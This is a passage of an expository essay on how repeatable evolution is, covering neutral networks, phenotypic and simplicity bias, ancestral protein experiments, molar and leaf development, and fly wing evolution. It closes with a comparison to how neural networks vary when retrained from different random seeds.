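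Simulations showed that common descent was the main reason the sequences filled so few dimensions. A random sample of working sequences filled as many dimensions as expected, but sequences that evolved from one ancestor filled far fewer, even when every lineage evolved separately from the start. Selection could explain a reduction from 2 dimensions to 1, but not from 200 to 2. Epistasis restricted the next few steps but allowed a greater variety of amino acids over longer periods, and it had little effect overall.

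Related proteins can continue to resemble each other long after they diverge because they share an ancestor. If changes fall on sites at random and two proteins are separated by an average of one change per site, about 37 per cent of their sites will never have changed and will still have the same inherited amino acid. If each site allowed ten equally common amino acids, two unrelated sequences would match at only 10 per cent of sites. Isakova and colleagues estimate that proteins have undergone roughly one change per site since the last common ancestor of all life, and that it would take about nine changes per site for them to resemble a random sample of working sequences.

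Similarity between relatives is therefore weak evidence that evolution would produce the same sequence again. Similarity between lineages with separate origins is better evidence, because they reached the same solution independently. The size of the unexplored space is much less certain. For DnaA, a protein that bacteria use to start copying their DNA, the model suggests there could be about 10^36 sequences beyond those that one group of bacteria occupies. That figure assumes the share of tolerated changes stays constant throughout the space, which Isakova and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic and makes the estimate too high.

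### Populations that stay on a plateau

A population can also drift through a large neutral network for a very long time without becoming fitter. Suppose a network has a million genotypes and only ten of them have a fitter neighbour. If each neutral step leads to a random member of the network, a population needs about 100,000 steps on average to find one of the ten. Real drift often takes longer, because each step leads only to a neighbour and the population can return to genotypes it has already visited.

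Srivastava and colleagues call such plateaus entropic traps. In a computer model of the growth of two-dimensional figures, 32 per cent of adaptive walks were still going after a million steps, and the rest had ended on a local peak. A population can leave an entropic trap without losing fitness, so these traps tend to be easier to escape than peaks.

Large populations may explore a plateau less freely than small ones. *Localization of neutral evolution* explains that when many neutral mutants compete, the population becomes concentrated in densely connected parts of the network. The paper attributes this to selection for robustness, since individuals there have more neutral neighbours and so fewer of their offspring carry harmful mutations. The population then rarely enters the narrow ridges that may lead to new phenotypes. If separate populations gather in the same dense region, this should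 delay their next step but also make it more repeatable, because they will have similar mutations available.

Repeatability on a plateau also depends on when researchers measure it. If 90 per cent of populations have not yet left the plateau, two randomly chosen populations share a phenotype at least 81 per cent of the time. If all the populations later move to ten equally common phenotypes, the figure falls to 10 per cent. A short experiment would find strong agreement only because most populations had not yet evolved a new phenotype.

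## Do phenotypes evolve because many genotypes produce them?

Some neutral networks are vastly larger than others. Among the shapes that 20-letter RNA strands form in the standard folding model, the most common has about ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* estimates that the ratio is over 10^50 for 100-letter strands. Random mutation therefore tends to produce some phenotypes far more often than others, which is called phenotypic bias. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports this bias in computer models of folding RNA, folding proteins and self-assembling shapes.

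Selection can act only on phenotypes that mutation has already produced. If mutation keeps producing the same few phenotypes, separate populations may evolve the same one even when a better one exists. They would still be unlikely to share a genotype, because so many genotypes produce a common phenotype. For example, one common shape formed by 20-letter sequences has a neutral network of 460 million sequences.

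### Which phenotype arrives first?

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculated how long a population waits for a new phenotype. If N individuals each have L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ, the population produces about NLμ mutations per generation. Let φ be the share of these mutations that produce the new phenotype. In a diverse population, the median wait in generations is

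T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

A population of a million individuals with 100-letter genotypes and a mutation rate of one in a million per letter produces 100 mutations per generation. A common phenotype with φ = 1/100,000 then appears about once every 1,000 generations, and a phenotype a thousand times rarer appears about once every million. The median waits are 693 and 693,000 generations.

In a population with few mutations, nearly all individuals have the same genotype, so adding more individuals mostly produces the same mutants again. The wait for a rare phenotype then depends on how fast the population drifts to new genotypes, and a larger population does not shorten it. The wait is still inversely proportional to φ, so the thousandfold difference remains.

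Higher fitness can make up for only part of this difference in how often phenotypes arise. Suppose the common phenotype arises a thousand times as often as the rare one, but has a fitness advantage of 1 per cent while the rare one has an advantage of 10 per cent. Each rare mutant is about ten times as likely to spread, yet the common phenotype still spreads first about 99 per cent of the time, and two populations take the same step 98 per cent of the time. If both phenotypes arose equally often, the fitter one would spread first 91 per cent of the time, and two populations would take the same step 83 per cent of the time. In this example, phenotypic bias makes evolution more repeatable, but it also makes the less fit phenotype the one that usually spreads first.

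A population that has taken the common phenotype might still reach the fitter one later. Schaper and Louis simulated a case where no single mutation led from either phenotype to the other. Their population of 1,000 strands of 12-letter RNA started on a neutral network of 1,932 sequences, where about 6.7 per cent of mutations produced a common shape and 0.15 per cent produced a rare one. They gave the common shape an advantage of 0.2 per cent and varied the advantage of the rare one. The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was much fitter.

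Part of the reason is that mutants can arrive in bursts. While a population stays on one genotype, mutation keeps producing the same neighbours. If the common shape is among them, it arises repeatedly in quick succession, which gives it several chances to escape early loss.

The effect depends on the rare phenotype arriving late. At higher mutation rates the simulated populations found the rare shape more often, and when a population has both shapes, selection can favour the fitter one. But a 45-fold difference in how often two shapes are produced is small for RNA. In simulations with 20-letter strands, the most common shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations, while more than 42 per cent of the shapes within one mutation of the network had not appeared after two billion generations.

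The total number of sequences that produce a shape only roughly predicts how soon it will appear. The network in the 20-letter simulation bordered about three quarters of the 11,219 possible shapes, and some of the shapes it did not border were common overall. The shapes a population is likely to find therefore depend on which ones are common near its own network.

### Why would common phenotypes be simple?

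The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The sequence 01 repeated ten times has a short description, but an irregular sequence of twenty digits may have none shorter than itself. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that in many systems, random inputs rarely produce any particular output with high K.

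The argument uses an output's probability to limit how long its shortest description can be. Anyone who knows the rules of a system can, in principle, try every input and list each output with its probability. A standard code then gives more probable outputs shorter labels. An output with probability P gets a label of about 1 − log₂P bits, which is about 11 bits when P is 1/1,024. The rules and the label together are enough to reconstruct the output. If the rules are short, a probable output must therefore have a short description, so a complex output, which has no short description, must be improbable.

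In practice the bound takes the form

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

where P(x) is the probability that a random input produces output x, K̃(x) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants for the system. Dingle and colleagues estimate a as the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs, divided by the highest complexity among them. With about a million outputs and a highest complexity of 40, a is 0.5. An output that scores 20 points higher than another then has an upper limit about a thousand times lower.

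The formula uses an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity because no general method can calculate the true value. Such a method would have to determine which programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for all programs. The researchers instead used a measure based on file compression, which gives low scores to sequences with many repeated patterns. This measure can be far too high. For example, it gives the digits of π a high score, as if they were random, although a short program can generate them.

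The bound worked well for 55-letter RNA, where fewer than 0.1 per cent of the shapes account for half of all sequences. It also worked for models of the daily rhythm in cells and of financial trading. It should hold when a system has many outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and short rules that do more than scale and add the inputs. Phenotypic bias doesn't guarantee simplicity, because a system whose rules were a large table of random numbers had strong bias but did not favour simple outputs. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers do not yet know exactly which systems will show simplicity bias.

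The formula sets an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* found that outputs with probabilities far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, so a random input usually produces an output with a probability fairly close to the limit. Complex outputs can still be common as a group because there are so many of them.

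Evolution starts from an existing phenotype, which affects which phenotypes are likely to appear next. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* extends the bound to mutations from one phenotype to another. The extended bound depends on how much information it takes to describe the new phenotype given the old one, so a complex phenotype can be easy to reach from another that closely resembles it.

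### Natural RNA and protein complexes

If phenotypic bias has shaped living things, the forms found in nature should resemble those that random genotypes produce, and for RNA they do. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that folding random sequences on a computer predicts very well how often different shapes occur in nature, even though the method ignores selection. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* describes earlier work by Dingle and colleagues, in which random 126-letter sequences closely matched natural RNAs in their number of paired stretches and in their robustness to mutation.

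Many proteins work in complexes of several units, and these complexes are symmetric more often than they would be if all arrangements were equally likely. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports that Johnston and colleagues (2022) explained this by simplicity. A symmetric complex repeats the same contacts between its units, so it takes less information to specify. Johnston and colleagues found a strong bias towards simple outputs in a model of protein assembly where square tiles stick together, and the same bias in RNA and in a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast. The case for protein complexes is less direct than for RNA, because the tile model leaves out most of the chemistry that holds real proteins together.

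### Could selection favour the same forms?

Natural selection might produce the same patterns, because symmetric complexes may be more stable or work better. Common phenotypes also tend to be robust, and selection can favour them for their robustness alone. *Biased Forms Most Beautiful* (Herrera-Álvarez, 2025) points out that a match between what mutation produces and what exists in nature is not enough to show that one caused the other.

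Selection for robustness should depend strongly on the mutation rate. In the worked example, each of the 100 letters has a one-in-a-million chance of mutating, which gives one mutation per 10,000 births. A phenotype that tolerated every mutation would therefore be at most 0.01 per cent fitter than one that tolerated none. That could hardly outweigh the rare phenotype's 9-point advantage, but the difference in arrival times could outweigh it. In Schaper and Louis's simulations, robustness mattered only at higher mutation rates, and mainly when the rare shape was not much fitter than the common one.

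The RNA comparison also suggests that selection for simple shapes had at most a limited effect. If such selection were strong, natural RNAs should have even simpler shapes than random ones, but the frequencies of shapes among random sequences predict those in nature well. Selection may still have determined each RNA's sequence and its function in the cell.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Deepa Agashe's group altered how *E. coli* copies its DNA, changing which kinds of mutation were common. Strains biased towards normally rare kinds of mutation had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations, while strains with an exaggerated version of the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. The supply of mutations therefore affects which adaptations are available. However, the bias came from the copying of DNA, not from some phenotypes having more genotypes than others.

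### Two ancestral proteins and sixteen DNA targets

The best test would be to measure everything a real ancestor could have produced and compare it with what evolved. Herrera-Álvarez, Patton and Thornton (2025), in *Ancient biases in phenotype production drove the functional evolution of a protein*, did this for a small part of the steroid hormone receptors. Metzger and colleagues had tested only two DNA targets in this family, the ancestor's own and the new one that some of its descendants bind. Herrera-Álvarez and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the two DNA letters that differ between those targets.

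The researchers used two reconstructed ancestors, one from before the change of target and one from after. The two proteins differ by 34 amino acid changes. Three of these, in the part that touches the DNA, were the main cause of the switch. In each ancestor, the researchers varied those three positions and one other, which again gives 160,000 variants. They tested both sets in the same kind of glowing yeast cells, with one strain for each of the 16 targets, for a total of 5.12 million pairs of protein and target. A machine sorted the cells by brightness, and sequencing identified the variants in each group. These measurements covered most of the pairs, and a statistical model filled in the rest.

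The researchers counted a variant as working if it glowed at least as brightly as the ancestor did with its own target. They called it specific if it worked on only one target. They measured bias, B, as 1 minus the entropy of the specific variants' distribution over the 16 targets, with the entropy scaled to a maximum of 1. B is 0 if the specific variants are spread evenly over the targets and 1 if they all bind the same one.

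| | Older ancestor | Younger ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Working variants out of 160,000 | 107 | 2,407 |
| Targets that at least one variant binds specifically | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Rank of the old target by number of variants | 1st | 7th |
| Rank of the new target by number of variants | 2nd | 1st |
| Chance of keeping the old target after eight changes | 90% | 7% |

For the older ancestor, B was 0.42, equivalent to about five equally common targets. More than 60 per cent of its specific variants bound either the old target or the new one, the two that its descendants later used. Nine other targets had no specific variants.

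The last row of the table comes from a model without selection for any particular target. The protein changes one amino acid at a time, every working variant is equally fit, and a change is more likely if more DNA mutations can cause it. Both calculations start from the older ancestor's four amino acids. With the rest of the protein also from the older ancestor, at least five changes were needed before any new target became possible, and after eight changes the chance of binding the new target was only 0.08 per cent. That target was the second most common overall, but the variants that bound it were far from the starting point. With the rest of the protein from the younger ancestor, the new target became the most likely outcome after six changes.

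The other 31 differences between the two ancestors account for this reversal. Herrera-Álvarez and colleagues estimate that these changes made binding to the old target 2.3 times as strong and binding to all the other targets 99 times as strong. Many variants that bound too weakly to work in the older protein worked in the younger one, and they connected sequences that had been isolated.

Both outcomes match history. The estrogen receptors, which descend from the older ancestor, kept the old target, and the line that led to the younger ancestor evolved the new one. *The structure of an ancient genotype-phenotype map shaped the functional evolution*, the later version of the study, concludes that the map helped cause both results.

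There is good evidence that bias helped to cause these outcomes, but it doesn't show that selection was unimportant. Between the older ancestor and the early bony vertebrates, no amino acid changed in the DNA-binding domain of one of the estrogen receptors. That suggests strong selection against change, and the researchers agree that selection probably helped to preserve the old target. They also accept that selection may have favoured the new target, but argue that this outcome was already likely.

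The general strengthening of binding must have come before the three changes that switched the protein's target, because the protein could not have tolerated them otherwise. But the experiments cannot show whether the shift away from the old target came before or after the switch. If it came after, it did not help cause the switch, and the map of the younger ancestor exaggerates how likely the new target was when the switch happened.

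Some of the limits on what could evolve were also temporary. Selection could not have produced a protein specific for any of the nine missing targets by changing only these four positions in the older ancestor, but later changes elsewhere in the protein made specificity for most of them possible. The study also examines only one switch of target, at positions the researchers chose mainly because they had changed during the protein's evolution.

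Because bias differs from place to place in the map, it makes evolution more repeatable mainly for close relatives. In the older ancestor's map, Herrera-Álvarez and colleagues compared the likely targets after eight changes for every pair of starting variants. When two variants were one change apart, the outcomes for one explained 88 per cent of the variation in the other's. This fell to 50 per cent at three changes apart and 2 per cent at eleven. The influence of the starting point also fades slowly. The bias in outcomes took an average of 42 changes, or 10.5 per position, to come close to its long-term level, while this part of the receptors has accumulated at most 2.2 changes per position in more than 500 million years.

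## Does development make the same body forms recur?

The steroid receptors show that a protein's structure can make some new functions much more likely than others. Body forms have another source of bias, because a mutation can change an animal's or plant's form only by changing how it grows. Li and colleagues describe experiments on fruit fly embryos in which mutations in the DNA switches that control genes often had several effects, and a small number of mutations was rarely enough to produce a new pattern of gene activity.

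*Developmental constraints and evolution* (John Maynard Smith and colleagues, 1985) uses "developmental constraint" both for limits on the forms that can arise and for biases in how often they arise. The difference matters for repeatability because selection can never produce a form that cannot grow at all, however useful it would be, but a population can still evolve a form that seldom arises, given enough time or strong enough selection.

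A form may be missing from nature because development can't produce it or rarely does, or because it arose often but worked badly and died out. Its absence alone doesn't tell us which explanation is right, so researchers try to measure what development produces before selection acts, or breed animals towards the missing form to see whether they reach it.

### One rule for three teeth

The lower molars of mammals form one after another, from front to back. Signals from the surrounding tissue prompt each new molar to start growing, while signals from the molars in front hold it back. A molar that starts late ends up small. Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall reported a rule for the relative sizes of mouse molars in *Evolution of murine dentitions along the path of least developmental resistance*, and published it in 2007 as the inhibitory cascade model. When they separated the second molar from the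 first in cultured mouse tissue, the second started sooner and grew larger.

Let a be the strength of activation and i the strength of inhibition, and measure every molar relative to the first. The second molar then has size a/i, and the third has size 2(a/i) − 1. Each molar therefore differs from the one in front of it by the same amount, and

M₃/M₁ = 2(M₂/M₁) − 1

| a/i | First molar | Second molar | Third molar |
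|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Halliday and Goswami (2013) explain in *Testing the inhibitory cascade model in Mesozoic and Cenozoic mammaliaforms* that, under this model, the second molar always makes up a third of the total size of the three molars. The molars should therefore get steadily larger along the row, get steadily smaller, or all be the same size. Leaving ties aside, this allows only two of the six possible size orders. If those two were equally likely, two unrelated lineages would have the same order half the time, compared with one time in six if all six were equally likely.

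Kavanagh and colleagues found that the mouse rule predicted the range of tooth proportions among related rodents with different diets. They concluded that diet drove the changes and development determined their path. Dogs and their relatives also fit the general pattern, according to *Unique inhibitory cascade pattern of molars in canids*. Meat-eating species have a large first molar and much smaller ones behind, while the molars of omnivorous species are closer in size. The two species with the smallest second molars have lost the third, much as in the first row of the table. But the same proportions can suit different diets, since equal-sized molars occur in plant-eating rodents and tend to occur in insect-eating canids.

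*The evolution of anthropoid molar proportions* found only limited support for the model among monkeys and apes. Several groups of monkeys followed it, but apes and one other group of monkeys departed from it markedly. The paper suggests that slower growth may have loosened the link between activation and inhibition.

The model also fits human relatives poorly. It predicts a slope of 2 when M₃/M₁ is plotted against M₂/M₁, but *Variation in Molar Size and Proportions in the Hominid Lineage* measured a slope of 1.23 for lower molars (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.53). The lower molars of eight species, including our own, do get steadily larger or smaller along the row. This supports the model only weakly, because a third of species would show such a trend even if the order of sizes were random.

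The rule has also worked better between species than within them. If development alone produced the pattern, individuals of one species should show it too, but Vitek, Roseman and Bloch (2020) note in *Mammal Molar Size Ratios and the Inhibitory Cascade at the Intraspecific Scale* that the model had so far failed to explain variation within species. They add that it is unclear what kind of sample would test it fairly. The cascade is therefore better supported as a bias that many lineages share than as a law that holds for all mammals.

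### Why do simple leaves keep evolving?

Flowering plants have switched many times between simple leaves, which have an unbroken outline, and complex leaves, which have lobes or separate leaflets. Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental bias explains the evolutionary trend towards simple leaf shapes*, classified thousands of herbarium specimens and used evolutionary trees to estimate how often each kind of switch occurred. Complex leaves became simple at a significantly higher rate than simple leaves became complex.

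Unequal rates of change between forms can make the same form recur even if lineages start out different. Suppose complex leaves become simple at four times the rate that simple leaves become complex. In the long run, 80 per cent of lineages will have simple leaves, whatever they began with, and two independent lineages will have the same type 68 per cent of the time.

To test whether development could cause the difference in rates, the researchers used an existing computer model of leaf growth. They first checked that changing its settings could reproduce the effects of two genes on the leaves of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories. They then repeatedly changed the settings at random, without selecting for any shape. The simulated leaves switched between types at rates close to those in the evolutionary trees. More combinations of settings produce simple leaves than complex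 ones, which resembles the bias towards simple shapes in RNA.

The simulation shows that developmental bias could be enough to explain the trend, but it doesn't rule out selection, which might also favour simple leaves. The result also depends on how well random changes to the model's settings represent real mutations, which may alter some aspects of growth much more often than others.

### Can selection overcome a bias?

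Breeding experiments test this directly. The eyespots in a row on the wings of the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* all form by the same developmental process, so butterflies with one large eyespot tend to have other large ones. In 2002, Beldade, Koops and Brakefield bred for butterflies with one large eyespot and one small one. The populations readily evolved this pattern, whichever of the two eyespots was selected to be larger. Shared development had made such butterflies uncommon, but it did not prevent them from evolving.

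Colour gave a different result from size. Allen and colleagues (2008) bred the same species for the proportions of black and gold in two eyespots. The colours evolved when they selected for the same change in both eyespots, but the eyespots did not evolve independently when they selected for opposite changes. This happened even though the starting variation in colour had looked much like the variation in size.

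The likely reason is how an eyespot forms. Cells at its centre release a signal that spreads outwards, and the surrounding cells take on a colour according to how much of it they receive. The strength of the signal can differ between eyespots, so their sizes can change separately. The response to the signal is a property of the whole wing tissue, so a mutation that alters this response changes the colours of several eyespots together.

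Related species also vary much more in the relative sizes of their eyespots than in their relative colours. But the failure to respond does not prove that separate colours are impossible, because a short experiment mostly uses the variation already present in its starting population. A rare mutation might have made the eyespots independent. Brattström and colleagues (2020) reported that eyespots diversified faster in butterflies that had escaped a developmental bias.

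### Fly wings over 185 million years

Even the longest selection experiments are too short to show whether developmental bias matters over the millions of years in which groups of species diverge. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) compared the wing differences that mutation produces in one species with those that have evolved among related species. They recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet on each of more than 50,000 wings. About 12,000 wings came from *Drosophila melanogaster* flies carrying new mutations, 17,000 from an ordinary population of the same species, and 21,000 from 117 kinds of fly, nearly all in the same family.

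The researchers described wing form by its size and 20 independent kinds of shape change, such as a shift in the position of a crossvein. All 21 had evolved, so none was under an absolute constraint, but some had evolved much more than others. The variation that new mutations produced in each kind of shape change explained 92 per cent of the differences in how fast species had diverged, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.02, so where mutation supplied ten times as much variation, species had diverged about ten times as fast. Mutational variation explained less, 67 per cent, when it was measured in flies that carried the mutations in only one of their two gene copies.

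*Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (Rohner and Berger, 2023) measures how development biases wing shape without using mutations. A fly's left and right wings share the same genes and environment, so small random differences between them must come from accidents of growth. Rohner and Berger measured these differences in 87 males of *Sepsis punctum*, a fly from a family that split from the *Drosophila* family about 64 million years ago. The parts of the wing that varied most between left and right were also those that differed most among 36 kinds of fly in the *Sepsis* family (r² = 0.77). The left-right differences also matched the effects of mutations in *Drosophila* (r² = 0.76), but they predicted divergence within the *Drosophila* family less well (r² = 0.38).

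A larger comparison, Rohner and Berger's *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (2025), used photographs and scientific drawings of wings from 933 species whose common ancestor lived about 185 million years ago. Divergence among 43 families still correlated strongly with the effects of mutations in *Drosophila* (r = 0.89) and with left-right differences in *Sepsis* (r = 0.87). Each correlation is based on only ten kinds of shape change, so the exact values are less certain than the number of species might suggest.

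These results are consistent with fly wings evolving towards different shapes, because two lineages can move in opposite directions along the axis where development produces the most variation. The lineages then differ most along that axis. Development predicts which features will change and which will stay alike, but not the direction in which a lineage will change.

### Why did wings evolve so slowly?

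Wings evolved much more slowly than the supply of mutations allowed, which suggests that this supply did not hold them back. Their rate of evolution was less than one ten-thousandth of what chance would produce without selection. Houle and colleagues calculate that 187 generations of mutation create as much variation as a million years of wing evolution, which is roughly ten million generations. Laboratory selection can change wing shape more in tens of generations than a typical lineage changed in a million years.

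Fly wings therefore combine three features that standard models struggle to explain together. They evolve slowly, they diverge in proportion to the variation that mutation supplies, and closely related species have very similar wings. Houle and colleagues compared these features with the predictions of several models:

| | Rate of divergence | In proportion to mutation? | Are close relatives alike? |
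|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wings | Low | Yes | Strongly |
| Chance changes without selection | High | Yes | Strongly |
| Selection in a direction that keeps changing | High | More than in proportion | Strongly |
| An optimum that wanders slowly without limit | Low | Hardly at all | Strongly |
| An optimum that wanders at moderate speed around a fixed average | Low | Partly | Weakly |

The supply of mutations could still limit evolution if nearly all of them were useless because they harmed the fly in other ways. But the usable share would have to be tiny, and about equally tiny for every kind of shape change. When Houle and colleagues counted a mutation as useless if it also altered other measured parts of the wing, the potential for evolution fell only about tenfold. Rohner and Berger looked for harmful side effects in 71 genetic lines of *Sepsis punctum* and found no link between wing shape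 and lifespan, growth rate, survival, body size or reproduction, although their experiment could have missed small effects.

They also found a slightly negative correlation between how fast wings evolved and how closely they followed the changes that development makes easiest. If development set the pace, the correlation should have been positive. Local adaptation is further evidence that wings can depart from the bias. In *Sepsis punctum*, populations at different latitudes differ mainly in the relative width of their wings, which is not the trait that varies most between left and right wings.

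### Do other traits follow the same pattern?

Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, looked for a similar relationship across a wide range of plants and animals. They measured evolvability as the heritable variation in a trait relative to the trait's average value. This is a less direct test of development than the fly studies, because selection has already acted on the variation in a living population. Their data covered 280 traits in populations of 33 living species, 130 traits compared across 96 species, and 589 fossil series.

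Traits with more heritable variation, or higher evolvability, had diverged more. Evolvability explained 30 per cent of the variation in divergence among populations, 12 per cent among species and 37 per cent within the fossil series. A trait with twice the evolvability had diverged about 38 per cent more among populations and 28 per cent more among species. The relationship is widespread but much weaker than in fly wings, and evolvability explains less than half of the variation in divergence.

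A shortage of variation is again not an obvious explanation. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* calculates that a trait with typical heritable variation would double in size in 770 generations under constant selection of typical strength. Holstad and colleagues estimate that a typical change between successive fossil samples would have needed only 29 generations, though the samples were typically about 35,000 years apart.

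They propose that the best value of a trait fluctuates too quickly for populations to keep up. Traits with plenty of heritable variation follow it closely and so change a lot, while traits with little variation lag behind and stay near the average. In their model, the variance of the trait is

D = Vr/(r + a)

where V is the variance of the best value, r is the rate at which the population adapts to it, and a is the rate at which it returns to its own average. If r equals a, the trait has half the variance of its optimum. If r is only a ninth of a, it has a tenth. Genetic variation can therefore affect divergence even when evolution has far more time than it needs.

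Holstad and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation doesn't work for fly wings. If every lineage fluctuated around the same average, close relatives would not resemble each other more than distant ones, but in flies they clearly do.

### Did selection shape development?

Selection may also cause developmental bias. Suppose that a wing flies well only if two veins are a certain distance apart. Selection would then stop species from diverging in that distance, and it might also favour genes that make growth more precise there. After millions of years, development would produce little variation in the features that selection keeps the same, so developmental bias would predict evolution without having caused it.

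Rohner and Berger consider this the more plausible explanation for fly wings. Larger flies tend to have differently shaped wings, probably because flight requires it, and these size-related changes align with both developmental variation and divergence among species. But when the researchers removed the effect of size on shape, divergence still had a correlation of 0.82 with mutation and 0.79 with left-right differences, so selection for the right shape at each size cannot be the whole explanation.

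Holstad and colleagues reject the idea for their own data. If selection had reshaped development, which should take a long time, the match should be at least as strong among species as among populations, but it was weaker. They also calculate that the strength of selection would have to vary at least ten-thousandfold between traits, which they consider implausible. These arguments may be weaker for fly wings, where the match has lasted much longer.

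Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes a simpler explanation, in which selection acts mainly on wing size. Many mutations change both size and shape, so when selection removes flies with wings of the wrong size, it also removes the accompanying shape changes. This slows the evolution of shape. The remaining shape changes still follow the pattern of mutation, so the aspects of shape that mutation changes most also diverge most.

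Two kinds of evidence support this. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, the ratio of heritable variation to new variation from mutation is about a fifth as large for wing size as for a typical shape feature, which suggests that selection removes variation in size most strongly. Cai also simulated populations of 500 flies under selection for size alone, using the measured effects of mutations. Shape in the simulations diverged in proportion to mutation but about a hundred times more slowly than it would have without selection, while real wings evolved more than ten thousand times more slowly. Stronger selection might close the gap, but nobody has measured whether selection on wing size is that strong in nature.

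Cai's model takes the pattern of mutation as given, so past selection could still have created it. If the pattern is instead a by-product of how wings grow, it should bias evolution in much the same way in a replay under new conditions. If past selection shaped it, a replay with different selection could produce a different bias, and other features would then diverge. Measuring the effects of new mutations in distantly related flies would help decide between these explanations, but so far researchers have mostly had to infer those effects from *Drosophila*.

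## What repeats when a neural network is trained again from another seed?

Replays are far easier with neural networks than with flies. A researcher changes the seed, trains again on the same data and compares the results. Even two runs from the same seed differ slightly, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, but this tends to change the loss very little. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), the losses of repeated runs with the same seed ended within 0.003 of each other.

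Average scores usually agree closely across seeds too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights from three seeds, and the three runs averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 over a set of tests. Scores on single tests vary more, and the same runs differed by up to 1.6 points on a test of grammar. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights and found that accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when the seed changed only the initial weights and not the order of the data.

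Some of this variation comes from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) studied two sizes of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. It fine-tuned each size (trained it further on a particular task) in 1,000 separate runs. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. The study estimated that with unlimited test questions, these would fall to 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's variation therefore came from which questions happened to be in the test, while most of the larger model's came from real differences in quality between runs.

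### Equal scores, different answers

The best-known early study of seeds, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small output layer. On new examples like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

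The copies also made many of the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions and disagreed on about 7 per cent. If their errors had been independent, two models with 84 per cent accuracy would have disagreed on at least 27 per cent (2 × 0.84 × 0.16).

McCoy and colleagues then gave the models a harder test of sentence pairs that share words but not meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on shared words will judge that it does. The models' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Results on most other parts of the test were fairly consistent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the models that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in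 separate loss basins.

A network can fail on unfamiliar inputs for two reasons. If relying on a misleading cue improves performance on the training data, every run should learn that cue and fail in the same way. The data may also allow many solutions that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The seed then helps determine which solution training finds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this second situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They looked for it by changing only the seed and checking whether performance on unfamiliar inputs varied.

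In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection from 50 seeds. In another, they fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on many more images, 30 times. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets, both in percentage points. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

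| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a run's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on altered ones. On ObjectNet, by contrast, average accuracy hardly varied between runs, but two runs gave different answers to 51 per cent of the pictures, compared with 16 per cent on ImageNet. Runs with similar average accuracy can therefore disagree on many pictures, especially when most of their answers are wrong.

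D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in language and medical models. They pretrained BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the models also associated professions with men or women, and the correlation between these associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Ten models that diagnose eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. The evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker, because chance could explain most of the variation within groups of patients with the same skin type.

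Selection made Lenski's populations similar in fitness on glucose but not on other sugars. Similarly, training makes networks agree on the kind of data they were trained on, but it may let them differ on all other data.

### Fifty pretraining runs

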